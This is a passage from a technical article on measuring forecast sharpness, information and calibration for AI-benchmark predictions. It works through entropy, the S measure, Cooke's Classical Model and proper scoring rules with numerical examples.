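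- Continuity: S has no sudden jumps as the probabilities change.
- Monotonicity: S rises whenever probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one without changing their order.

The last axiom excludes some obvious measures. One is the sum of each probability's distance from an equal share, rescaled. With four outcomes, it gives ⅔ to both (0, 0, ½, ½) and (0, 0, ¼, ¾), although the second is more concentrated.

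To calculate S, sort the n probabilities from smallest to largest and call them p₁ to pₙ. At step j, let m be the total probability of the outcomes not yet passed, including the current one, and l the number of those outcomes. Then

S = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ (m − l × pⱼ), for j from 1 to n − 1.

Each term is the amount by which an outcome's probability falls short of an equal share of the remaining probability, divided by the largest transfer possible at that step. For example, a forecaster might divide FrontierMath scores into four bands and assign 10% to scores below 25, 60% to 25–50, 25% to 50–75 and 5% to higher scores.

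| Step | pⱼ | m | l | m − l × pⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.35 |

The three terms add up to 1.80, and dividing by 3 gives S = 0.60. A quicker way to get the same answer is to multiply the sorted probabilities by −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1 and add the results. For comparison, a forecaster who ruled out two of the four bands and split the probability equally between the other two would score 0.67.

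S and entropy usually rank forecasts the same way, but not always. Syrjänen compares (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) with (0, 0.05, 0.27, 0.68). The second forecast is sharper by S, 0.75 against 0.67, because it has a clear favourite. It is less sharp by entropy, 1.11 bits against 1.00 (bits are the units when logarithms are base 2), because it gives a third outcome a 5% probability. Entropy is more sensitive to small probabilities, so it suits a reader who cares whether the forecaster has ruled out an outcome.

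For a continuous quantity on a range of length L, S compares the density at every pair of points:

S = (1 / 2L) × ∬ |f(y) − f(z)| dy dz

If a forecast spreads its probability evenly over w points and puts none elsewhere, the score is 1 − w/L, the share of the range that the forecaster has excluded. With flat tails, the Narrow Cybench forecast scores 0.68 and the Wide one scores 0.42.

The weakness of S is that it requires a range of finite length L and depends heavily on that length. Someone who knows only that the record on SWE-bench Verified is 71.7% might spread the probability evenly from there to 100%. This forecast has an S of 0.72 on the full range from 0 to 100%, which looks impressive, but an S of 0 on the range that is still possible. The formula S_L = 1 + (ℓ/L)(S_ℓ − 1) converts a score from a range of length ℓ to a longer one of length L, provided the forecast lies inside the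 shorter range. Changing the range in this way never changes which of two forecasts is sharper.

For revenue and other quantities without an upper limit, Syrjänen suggests choosing a common range that holds at least 99% of the probability in every forecast and truncating every forecast to that range. The scorer should publish the range with the scores, because a very wide range pushes every S close to 1.

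### When progress either stalls or jumps

Suppose a forecaster thinks a benchmark score is equally likely to stall near 30% or jump to near 90%, and spreads each half of the probability evenly over four points. The table compares this forecast with three others.

| Forecast | 80% interval width | Standard deviation | Equivalent width from entropy | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 28–32, half on 88–92 | 62.4 | 30.0 | 8 | 0.92 |
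| Even from 56 to 64 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 8 | 0.92 |
| Even from 40 to 80 | 32 | 11.5 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Even from 0 to 100 | 80 | 28.9 | 100 | 0 |

The split forecast has a larger standard deviation than a forecast of complete ignorance, but by entropy and S it is among the sharpest in the table, because it excludes 92 of the 100 points. The measures also disagree in Syrjänen's four-outcome examples. With outcomes numbered 0 to 3, the forecast (0.16, 0, 0, 0.84) has a variance of 1.20, almost as large as the 1.25 of an even spread, but its S is 0.89.

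The measures disagree because standard deviation reflects how far apart the possible scores are, while entropy and S reflect how many scores remain possible. The right choice depends on how people will use the forecast. A safety team that can prepare one plan for a stall and another for a jump learns a lot from the split forecast. Someone who has to commit to a single number, and whose losses grow with the error, learns very little, because any choice could be off by at least 30 points. S and entropy could also mislead that person, because they are identical for the first two rows even though the scores in the second are all within eight points of each other.

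Few surveys would reveal the split. The forecast's 10% and 90% quantiles are 28.8 and 91.2, and any number from 32 to 88 is a median. If the forecaster reports 60 and the scorer spreads the probability evenly between quantiles, the equivalent width rises from 8 points to 90 and S falls from 0.92 to 0.20. The resulting distribution is nearly even and puts most of its probability on scores the forecaster considers impossible. Asking for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles recovers part of the shape and reduces the equivalent width to about 45 points. An organiser who expects some forecasters to predict either a stall or a jump should let them draw a curve or give probabilities for ranges of scores.

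The choice of spread measure matters much less for ordinary forecasts with one peak. Syrjänen tested S on global rainfall forecasts made three days ahead and found that it closely matched 90% interval width and standard deviation across regions.

### Yes/no questions

A yes/no forecast is a single probability p, so its spread depends on how far p is from 50%. With two outcomes, S reduces to |2p − 1|, which is 0 at 50%, 0.8 at 10% or 90%, and 1 at 0% or 100%. Entropy and variance rank yes/no forecasts in the same order.

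Distance from 50% is a misleading measure of sharpness when the event is rare or common. Suppose that 10% of past questions on whether AI companies would miss announced release dates resolved yes. On a new set of these questions, one forecaster answers 10% every time. Another answers 2% on half the questions and 18% on the other half. Both are 40 points from 50% on average, but the first has only repeated the base rate. Their average distances from 10% are 0 and 8 points. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) similarly treats sharpness as the information that a predictor preserves, and a constant predictor preserves none. The base rate should come from earlier questions, because computing it from the outcomes of the questions being scored would make the measure depend on the results. For very rare events, the scorer should measure the distance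 in log-odds, because 1% and 0.1% are less than a point apart but differ about tenfold in odds.

A forecaster who gives one event a 2% chance and another 8% may be drawing a real distinction or adding noise. One way to find out is to sort the forecasts into groups, replace each forecast with its group's average, and compare the Brier scores before and after. (The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better.) Suppose a group contains equal numbers of 2% and 8% forecasts, which all become 5%. If the events given 2% happen 2% of the time and those given 8% happen 8% of the time, averaging worsens the mean Brier score from 0.0466 to 0.0475. If both kinds happen 5% of the time, averaging removes noise and improves the score by the same 0.0009.

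Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, ran a test of this kind on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. They coarsened the probabilities to match common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, and accuracy consistently fell, so the finer distinctions in that tournament did contain information. An AI survey is usually far too small to repeat this test. In the example above, the 0.0009 difference would reach two standard errors only after about 830 independent questions. A yearly survey with a dozen questions can't show whether a forecaster's 2% differs meaningfully from 8%, though it may be able to test coarser distinctions, such as 20% against 60%.

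Rounding forecasts to fixed values is a less reliable version of the test because it can correct overconfidence. If a forecaster says 97% when 90% would be right, rounding to 90% improves the score, which makes real distinctions look worthless. An alternative is to add random noise to the log-odds of each forecast, repeat this many times, and find how much noise clearly worsens the average score. If a little noise is enough, the forecaster's distinctions were fine-grained and informative.

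### Summarizing the spread over many questions

An average width doesn't show how much the widths vary. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend a sharpness diagram, which shows each forecaster's interval widths as a box plot. The box covers the middle half of the widths, a line marks the median, and whiskers extend to the 5th and 95th percentiles. The box is lower when the intervals are narrower, and taller when the forecaster is much more certain on some questions than on others. A forecaster who gave the same distribution every time would have a box with no height. In the wind study, the method that carried the latest reading forward had the most variable widths.

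Narrow's four widths are 8, 14, 10 and 8 points, and Wide's are 24, 43, 40 and 45. With so few values, plotting each one is better than drawing a box plot. Wide's smallest width is well above Narrow's largest, so the difference in their averages doesn't come from one unusual question.

Variation in width is useful only if the questions differ in difficulty. *ScoringBench* (2026), a test suite for models that predict from tables of data, reports this variation separately as "dispersion" and gives the same warning. Once the results are in, a scorer can check whether the widest intervals went with the largest errors, as Narrow's did. Narrow's medians missed by 20.0 points on Cybench, 12.6 on OSWorld, 7.1 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.7 on FrontierMath, and the interval widths were 14, 10, 8 and 8 points respectively. If Narrow had made every interval three times as wide, all four would have contained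 the result, and the average width would have been 30 points, less than Wide's 38. Narrow may therefore have had a good sense of which benchmarks were hardest to predict but underestimated the difficulty. This is only suggestive, since the factor of three was chosen in hindsight and there are only four questions.

Averaging interval widths measured on different scales is misleading, because the ranking of forecasters can depend on the choice of units. Suppose Ann's intervals are 10 points wide on a benchmark and $30 billion wide on revenue, while Ben's are 30 points and $15 billion. With revenue in billions, the average widths are 20 for Ann and 22.5 for Ben, so Ann looks sharper. Switching to millions changes the averages to 15,005 and 7,515, which makes Ben look about twice as sharp as Ann.

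A sharpness diagram needs a separate panel for each scale. The safest way to get a single number is to take the ratio of the two forecasters' widths on each question, then the geometric mean of those ratios. Ann's widths are a third of Ben's on the benchmark and twice Ben's on revenue, so the geometric mean is 0.82. By the same method, Narrow's widths are 0.26 times Wide's. The ratios don't depend on the units, such as the currency unit, but the scorer still has to choose whether to measure widths in points or log-odds, and in dollars or log dollars.

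### Choosing a measure

Interval width, despite its faults, is the best measure for most AI surveys, because they collect three quantiles and the other measures depend on parts of the distribution that the forecaster never stated. Entropy and S are more useful when forecasters give a whole curve or when the outcomes have no natural order. Standard deviation makes no sense for a question such as which company will have the top-ranked model, because it would depend on the order in which the companies were listed.

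Entropy and S also work for a question about dates with "never" as one more outcome, provided the organisers fix the bands of years in advance, because both measures depend on the bands. For example, the expert forecast of artificial general intelligence in LEAP's spring 2026 round puts 20% in each of the four periods between its quartiles and 20% on "never". S would be exactly 0 if those periods were the bands, and higher if each band were a decade.

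| Question | Measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, three quantiles | Interval width | Use log-odds near the ceiling |
| Benchmark score, whole curve | Entropy or S, with standard deviation beside it | A large disagreement suggests two peaks |
| Revenue or time horizon | Interval width on a log scale | Keep out of averages with benchmark points |
| Which company or method will lead | S or discrete entropy | Give every forecaster the same list of options |
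| Date of a milestone | Width of the conditional years, with the probability of "never" | For S or entropy, fix the bands beforehand |
| Yes/no event | Distance from the base rate | Take the base rate from earlier questions |

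## Measuring information against a reference

A forecaster who knows only the current record can already rule out much of the scale. To measure what a forecast adds, a scorer therefore compares it with a reference distribution, which represents the beliefs of someone without the forecaster's knowledge. The usual measure of the difference is relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Relative entropy

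Suppose the reference gives a 50% probability to each half of a benchmark's range, and a forecaster gives 90% to the upper half and 10% to the lower. The forecaster's probability is 1.8 times the reference's in the upper half and 0.2 times in the lower. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of these ratios, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities:

0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats

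With more bins, the formula is Σ p ln(p / r), where p is the forecaster's probability for a bin and r is the reference's. For a forecaster's density f and a reference density g, it becomes ∫ f(y) ln(f(y) / g(y)) dy. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and dividing by 0.69 converts it to bits.

Relative entropy is 0 if the forecast and the reference are identical, and positive otherwise. A forecaster who put all the probability in the upper half would score ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and one who put it all in a single quarter would score twice that. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them in the example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. With the forecast first, relative entropy is the margin by which the forecaster expects to beat the reference under the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule.

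A forecast's relative entropy against a uniform reference over L points is ln L minus the forecast's entropy. Changing units shifts both terms equally, so the difference stays the same. On a range from 0 to 100, ln L is 4.61. Narrow's Cybench forecast has an entropy of 3.49 with flat tails, so it scores about 1.1 nats.

Relative entropy against the long-run distribution measures only how much a forecaster claims to know. In the simulation, the ideal and sign-reversed forecasters get the same relative entropy, although the sign-reversed one always points in the wrong direction. Anyone who rewards information therefore also needs to check calibration.

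### Cooke's Classical Model

Roger Cooke's Classical Model combines the two to weight the members of an expert panel by their performance. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) count more than a hundred panels that have used the model, on subjects from volcanoes to public health.

The analyst first gives the experts two kinds of question. The target questions are the ones the analyst wants answered, and nobody knows their answers. The calibration questions, or seed questions, come from the same field, and the analyst knows their answers or soon will. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend at least 15.

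The experts usually state 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each question, which divide the possible values into four bins with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The method also works with other quantiles, such as Narrow and Wide's 10%, 50% and 90%, which give bins with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1.

The analyst then counts how often the true answers to the N seed questions fell in each bin. If s is the share of answers in a bin and p is the probability the expert gave it, the test statistic is

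T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

This is again relative entropy, now between what happened and what the expert predicted. The calibration score is the p-value of a likelihood-ratio test, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large. The analyst finds this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. The score is near 1 when the answers fit the stated probabilities well and near 0 when they fit badly.

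The information score is the relative entropy of the expert's forecast against a reference, averaged over the questions. With a uniform reference, r is the bin's share of the range:

information = average over questions of Σ p ln(p / r)

The range for each question runs from the lowest to the highest of the experts' quantiles and the true answer, extended by 10% of its length at each end. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, lets the analyst choose the size of the extension but warns that a large one makes every expert look informative.

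Finally, the analyst multiplies each expert's calibration and information scores to get a weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get a weight of zero, though their quantiles still help set the range. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information scores.

Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine experts answered 13 seed questions. Calibration scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45. The worst-calibrated expert had the highest information score, 2.34 nats on the target questions, but got no weight. Two other experts got all the weight, 65% and 35%. Within a panel, calibration scores typically differ by several orders of magnitude and information scores by a factor of about three, so calibration normally dominates the product,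 as Cooke intended.

### Scoring Narrow and Wide

On SWE-bench Verified, Narrow's quantiles were 84, 88 and 92. On a range from 0 to 100, the calculation is as follows.

| Narrow's bin | p | r | p ln(p / r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 84 | 0.10 | 0.84 | −0.21 |
| 84 to 88 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 88 to 92 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Above 92 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The total is 1.65 nats. Wide's quantiles of 70, 82 and 94 give 0.82 nats, about half as much.

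Cooke's rule gives a different range. The lowest and highest values are Wide's 70 and 94, with the result of 80.9 between them. Extending this 24-point span by 10% at each end gives a range from 67.6 to 96.4, on which Narrow scores 0.63 and Wide scores 0.004. Wide's forecast hasn't changed, but it looks almost uniform on this range because its own quantiles set both ends. Any forecaster whose quantiles set both ends and whose median is near the middle will score close to zero, however narrow the interval.

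A forecaster's information score also depends on the other participants' answers. If a third forecaster had answered 58, 75 and 96, the range would run from 54.2 to 99.8. Narrow's score would rise to 0.97 and Wide's to 0.19, although neither had changed their answers. Hanea and Nane call the information score a group-dependent measure for this reason, and Cooke warns against exact comparisons between studies.

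The result can affect the information score because Cooke's range includes the outcomes, although he writes that the score doesn't depend on them. If Narrow were the only forecaster, Narrow would score 0.004 with a result of 86, which is inside the interval. With the actual result of 80.9, the range extends downwards to include it, and Narrow would score 0.13. The forecast looks more informative because it missed the answer, which should never happen with a measure of sharpness.

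The range then carries over into the weights. The next table applies the model to all four benchmarks without a cut-off.

| | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Results in each bin, lowest to highest | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 3, 0 |
| Calibration score | 0.062 | 0.42 |
| Average information, range 0 to 100 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Average information, Cooke's range | 0.78 | 0.006 |
| Weight, range 0 to 100 | 32% | 68% |
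| Weight, Cooke's range | 95% | 5% |

Wide gets about two-thirds of the weight with a fixed range, but with Cooke's range Narrow gets nearly all of it, despite missing three results out of four. Two forecasters are too few for this method, and one person rarely sets every range on a panel of ten or twenty. But the example shows that calibration dominates only when the information scores are reasonably close.

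When the reference range changes, differences between information scores are much more stable than ratios. On SWE-bench Verified, Narrow scores higher than Wide by 0.83 nats on the full range, 0.63 on Cooke's range and 0.79 with the third forecaster added, while the ratios of their scores are 2, about 165 and 5 respectively. Hanea and Nane allow a fixed range of 0 to 100 for percentages. Anyone scoring benchmark forecasts should use that range and publish the differences between forecasters' scores rather than the ratios.

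The calibration scores in the table are also fragile. The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation for small samples, and exact calculation gives p-values of 0.12 for Narrow and 0.50 for Wide. If Wide's median on SWE-bench Verified had been 80 instead of 82, all four results would have fallen between Wide's median and 90% quantile. Wide's calibration score would then have been 0.062, the same as Narrow's, even though Wide's intervals contained every result.

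Hanea and Nane give a similar example with ten questions. Two experts state identical 90% intervals and differ only in four medians. One expert's four medians are exactly right, but the model counts a result equal to the median as falling in the bin below it. This puts too many results in that bin, so this expert scores 0.39 while the other scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against interpreting differences between scores that are well above 0.05.

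An information score doesn't always track interval width. On a range from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane compare an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 with one who answers 15, 17 and 75. The second interval is three times as wide, but the two experts score almost the same (1.14 and 1.15), because the second puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

### Choosing a reference for AI progress

A uniform reference represents someone who knows only the limits of the scale. Anyone who follows AI also knows the current record and usually how fast it has been rising, and both can serve as references.

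A reference that puts all its probability on today's record score is useless, because every forecast that allows for change is infinitely far from it. A better reference spreads its probability evenly between that record and the maximum possible score. A trend reference extrapolates past gains to the date being forecast and bases its spread on the errors of earlier extrapolations.

Suppose an extrapolation for SWE-bench Verified gave quantiles of 72, 82 and 92. These figures are invented, but the 55% record is the real one from before the o3 announcement. The table scores Narrow and Wide alongside two people with no knowledge of their own. One copies the extrapolation, and the other knows only the record and spreads the probability evenly above it.

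| Reference | Narrow | Wide | Copies the trend | Knows only the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 100 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 55 to 100 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Trend | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.34 |

Against the uniform reference on 0 to 100, the person who copies the trend scores 0.93 nats and beats Wide. Someone who knows only the record gets two-thirds of Wide's score. Beating a uniform reference is therefore easy when a trend line exists, and a published information score means little without the trend's score beside it.

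In the last row, the person who knows only the record scores 0.34 against the trend, more than three times Wide's score, because their forecast is vague. Relative entropy is positive whenever two distributions differ, so a forecast wider than the trend also gets a positive score. Against any reference that isn't uniform, the measure shows how far a forecast departs from the reference rather than how sharp it is.

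A simple remedy is to score every forecast against the same uniform reference and subtract the trend's score. On the range 0 to 100, Narrow is then 0.72 nats sharper than the trend, Wide is 0.11 nats less sharp, and the forecast of the person who knows only the record is 0.39 nats less sharp. On the range 55 to 100, the differences are 0.68, −0.10 and −0.28, so the signs and the order stay the same.

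Forecasts made in 2022 show how far a forecast can depart from a reference. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares forecasts by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, with the default inputs to an Epoch AI model of when transformative AI will arrive. For yearly growth in spending, the superforecasters' 90% interval was 6.4 to 11%, while Epoch AI's 80% interval was 34 to 91.4%. Epoch AI's figures extrapolate historical trends, according to the post.

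The superforecasters score about 2.5 nats against a uniform reference from 0 to 100%. If their forecast and the trend forecast both follow normal curves on a logarithmic scale, they score about 12.5 nats against the trend, 12 of which come from the distance between the centres. This large score reflects a strong disagreement with the trend, but only outcomes can show whether the superforecasters were wise to disagree. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their interval draws on forecasts for 2024 to 2050, and growth could continue for several years before slowing.

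For quantities that grow by multiples, choosing a uniform reference or a log-uniform one, which gives equal probability to each doubling, can reverse how two forecasters rank. Suppose one forecaster gives 4, 8 and 16 hours for a time horizon and another gives 30, 45 and 60. Against a uniform reference from 0 to 100 hours, the first scores 1.44 nats and the second 0.54. Against a log-uniform reference from 1 to 100 hours, the first scores 0.53 and the second 1.14.

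Hanea and Nane suggest switching from a uniform to a log-uniform reference when the experts' answers span more than four orders of magnitude, but they acknowledge that no theory supports this rule of thumb. The rule would leave most questions about time horizons and revenue with a uniform reference. It is better to match the reference to the scale on which the quantity grows, as with interval widths.

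### Tests on real panels

Most evidence for the Classical Model comes from seed questions, because the answers to the target questions rarely become known. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, most with ten seed questions. Of 320 experts, only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Weighting the experts by performance gave a higher product of calibration and information than weighting them equally in 31 of the 33 studies. That comparison set and tested the weights on the same questions, which favours performance weighting. When the weights were tested on other questions, performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies.

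Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020). They set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions, scored the combined forecasts on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten questions has 45 such splits, each with two test questions. Performance weights had the higher average product in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be about one in five million.

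The whole gain came from information, since the average calibration score on the held-out questions was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). Halving a 90% interval adds about 0.6 nats to the information score, whatever the interval's starting width. Cooke and colleagues' statement that doubling the score roughly corresponds to halving the interval is therefore true only for low scores. The median expert in Hanea and Nane's collection of past studies scored 1.47, and would have to make the intervals about five times narrower to double that.

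Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the medians of the combined forecasts were from the truth. Compared with simply averaging the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.65 times smaller when they combined the experts' distributions with performance weights, and 1.46 times smaller with equal weights. They call the first figure a 65% reduction, but errors fell by about 39%. Most of this came from combining whole distributions, since performance weights reduced the error by only about 12% relative to equal weights. The paper describes no held-out questions for this comparison, so even the 12% may be an overestimate.

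In another test, Cooke and colleagues checked whether experts really differ in skill or some merely had bad luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts were luck, the real panel should look like a typical shuffled one. The real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

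This is good evidence that performance is consistent from one question to the next. Cooke and colleagues also argue that it refutes the view that equal weights are at least as good. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even if ten questions are too few to show reliably who is better. Shuffling also can't distinguish a poor forecaster from a good one who was tired for the whole session.

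### Objections and Cooke's replies

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asks whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question. A proper scoring rule for single questions would encourage this, but the calibration score depends on the whole set of answers. Suppose an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for ten questions and already knows that, of the first nine results, five fell between the 5% quantile and the median and four between the median and the 95% quantile. If the tenth result falls just above the median, the calibration score is 0.55. If the expert deliberately sets the last interval to miss the result, the score rises to 0.68, because a calibrated expert should have about one miss in ten.

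Cooke replies that experts do best in the long run by reporting their true beliefs. His proof assumes independent questions with the same bin probabilities. As the number of questions grows, an expert who reports false probabilities will almost certainly fall below the cut-off and receive zero weight, while an honest one keeps a positive expected weight. The argument therefore depends on the cut-off. It is a fair defence for a panel whose members answer every question before seeing any results, but it is weaker for a survey of a dozen benchmarks, and weaker still for a website where people can revise their forecasts as results come in.

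The weights also depend heavily on which questions the analyst chooses. Cooke and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 study of ice sheets that had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. They calculated the weights using each of the 560 possible groups of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one group, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but can't validate a particular set of weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the same uncertainty as a problem that equal weights avoid.

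The calibration score also assumes that results are independent, but benchmark scores often share a cause. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that calibrated experts tend to look miscalibrated when results share a cause.

Some critics tested the weights on held-out questions and found less benefit. One common method removes a single question, sets the weights using the rest and scores the combined forecast on the missing one. Colson and Cooke object that this method is biased. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong improves that expert's record, so the expert gains weight on the question where that weight does the most harm.

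Cooke also disputes the critics' calculations, reporting that a 2011 analysis by Flandoli and colleagues chose the cut-off incorrectly and confused uniform with log-uniform references. But his corrected figures don't help his case. For a study of Vesuvius, the 2011 analysis had found a product of 0.377 for performance weights and 0.365 for equal weights. The corrected code gives 0.231 and 0.380, so performance weights, Cooke's method, go from narrowly ahead to clearly behind. In the other study he compares, performance weights still beat equal weights, but their score falls from 0.093 to 0.072.

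The evidence is also partly circular. Supporters have mostly judged the method by its own measure, the product of calibration and information, and some of their comparisons used the same questions that set the weights. Testing on held-out questions avoids this reuse. The comparison of medians partly addresses the reliance on the method's own measure, because the method doesn't reward medians for being close to the truth.

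Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts with known answers. Weights based on a version of the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule, were competitive with the Classical Model on calibration and percentage error. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five measures of accuracy on 6,864 estimates from 49 Classical Model studies and found that the measures behave differently. The case for weighting experts by performance is therefore stronger than the case for the Classical Model's particular product of two scores.

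### Use on AI forecasts

No published study appears to have applied the Classical Model to forecasts of AI progress. The closest work is on AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA, a four-step protocol that aims to reduce overconfidence, to collect expert estimates of how much language models would add to particular risks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses panels of language models for risk estimates, cites Cooke's weights only as related work.

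*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a panel of language models and gives more weight to those whose answers change less between rounds. A model that repeated the same wrong probability every time would get the most weight.

One likely reason is a shortage of suitable questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on, and that collecting their judgements takes a lot of time and money. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate on.

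Yearly benchmark surveys could supply the missing questions. Hanea and Nane think the best seed questions are predictions in the experts' own field that resolve soon after the interviews, and a year-end benchmark score fits that description. An organiser could use this year's benchmarks as seed questions and a milestone in the 2030s as the target.

However, the model assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the targets. A good record on one-year benchmark questions may not carry over to a question about the next decade, and nobody can check until the decade is over. The format of most AI surveys is another obstacle. They send questionnaires to large numbers of experts, a practice Cooke and colleagues discourage, recommending interviews or supervised group sessions instead.

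## Scoring spread and accuracy together

Cooke's Classical Model measures calibration and information separately over a whole set of questions, then multiplies them. A scoring rule instead turns the forecast and result for each question into a single number that reflects both accuracy and spread. The scorer then averages these numbers over the questions. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better, though some authors reverse the sign.

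### Scores that reward false confidence

If a tournament rewarded only narrow intervals, the best entry would be a list of single numbers. Some scores that depend on the result have a similar fault. Two examples are the density a forecast puts on the actual result and the probability it puts within two points of that result. Under either score, a forecaster gains by moving probability from less likely values to those around the one they think most likely.

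*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) tested both ideas on 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a normal curve centred on the average of five computer forecasts, with a standard deviation of r times the spread among the five. The typical error was 3.30 millibars and the typical spread only 2.13, so r needed to be well above 1. Scoring by density made r = 0.05 look best, and scoring by the probability placed within one millibar of the outcome made r = 0.02 look best. Both values amount to claiming near certainty. Under four proper scores, the best r was between 1.62 and 2.41. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains that the US government's flu forecasting contests made a similar mistake until the 2018–19 season, when they scored forecasts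 by the logarithm of this kind of tolerance score.

Even when a scorer requires correct overall coverage, choosing the method with the narrowest average interval can reward overconfidence. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose volatility changes from step to step and compared methods for making 95% intervals. Intervals from the true distribution at each step covered 95.01% of 100,000 outcomes and averaged 4.00 units in width. A method designed to minimize average width at the same coverage covered 94.98% and averaged 3.79 units, because it shrank the interval to a single point when uncertainty was greatest.

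Proper scoring rules avoid these faults, because an honest report has the best expected score. If G is the forecaster's belief, F is any other distribution and S is a proper score, then

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)], where Y follows G.

The rule is strictly proper if only the honest report minimizes the expected score. That expectation uses the forecaster's own beliefs, so the rule rewards honest reporting but doesn't ensure that the beliefs are accurate.

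A proper score also determines how to trade calibration against sharpness, which the 2007 rule leaves open. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster looks miscalibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but is clearly more useful. The second forecaster also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

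### Quantile loss and the interval score

The simplest proper scores for a numerical forecast apply to a single quantile. If q is the quantile at level τ and y is the result, the quantile loss (or pinball loss) is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below it.

The penalty for a 90% quantile forecast, q, is 0.9 for each point by which the result exceeds q, or 0.1 for each point by which it falls short. Raising q by a point therefore lowers the penalty by 0.9 if the result is higher and raises it by 0.1 if the result is lower. These effects balance on average when the result has a 10% chance of exceeding q, which is what a 90% quantile means. The result on Cybench was 82, so Narrow's 90% quantile of 69 receives a penalty of 0.9 × 13 = 11.7, and Wide's 88 receives 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

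The interval score applies the same idea to both ends of an interval. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the result with probability 1 − α, it is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval).

The interval score equals the sum of the quantile losses at the interval's two ends, multiplied by 2/α. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 10 to the score.

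| Benchmark | Narrow's width | Narrow's penalty | Narrow's score | Wide's score (all width) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Cybench | 14 | 130 | 144 | 43 |
| OSWorld | 10 | 76 | 86 | 40 |
| FrontierMath | 8 | 0 | 8 | 45 |
| Average | 10 | 59.25 | 69.25 | 38 |

Wide has the better average score, although Narrow does far better on the one question where both intervals contained the result. Cybench accounts for just over half of Narrow's total. Without it, the averages would be 44.3 and 36.3, and Wide would still lead, but by less than half as much.

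Forecasters worsen their expected score if they report an interval narrower or wider than the one they believe. For example, if a forecaster's belief is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the honest 80% interval is 25.6 points wide and has an expected score of 35.1, where lower is better. Halving the width raises the expected score to 44.4, and doubling the width raises it to 51.6.

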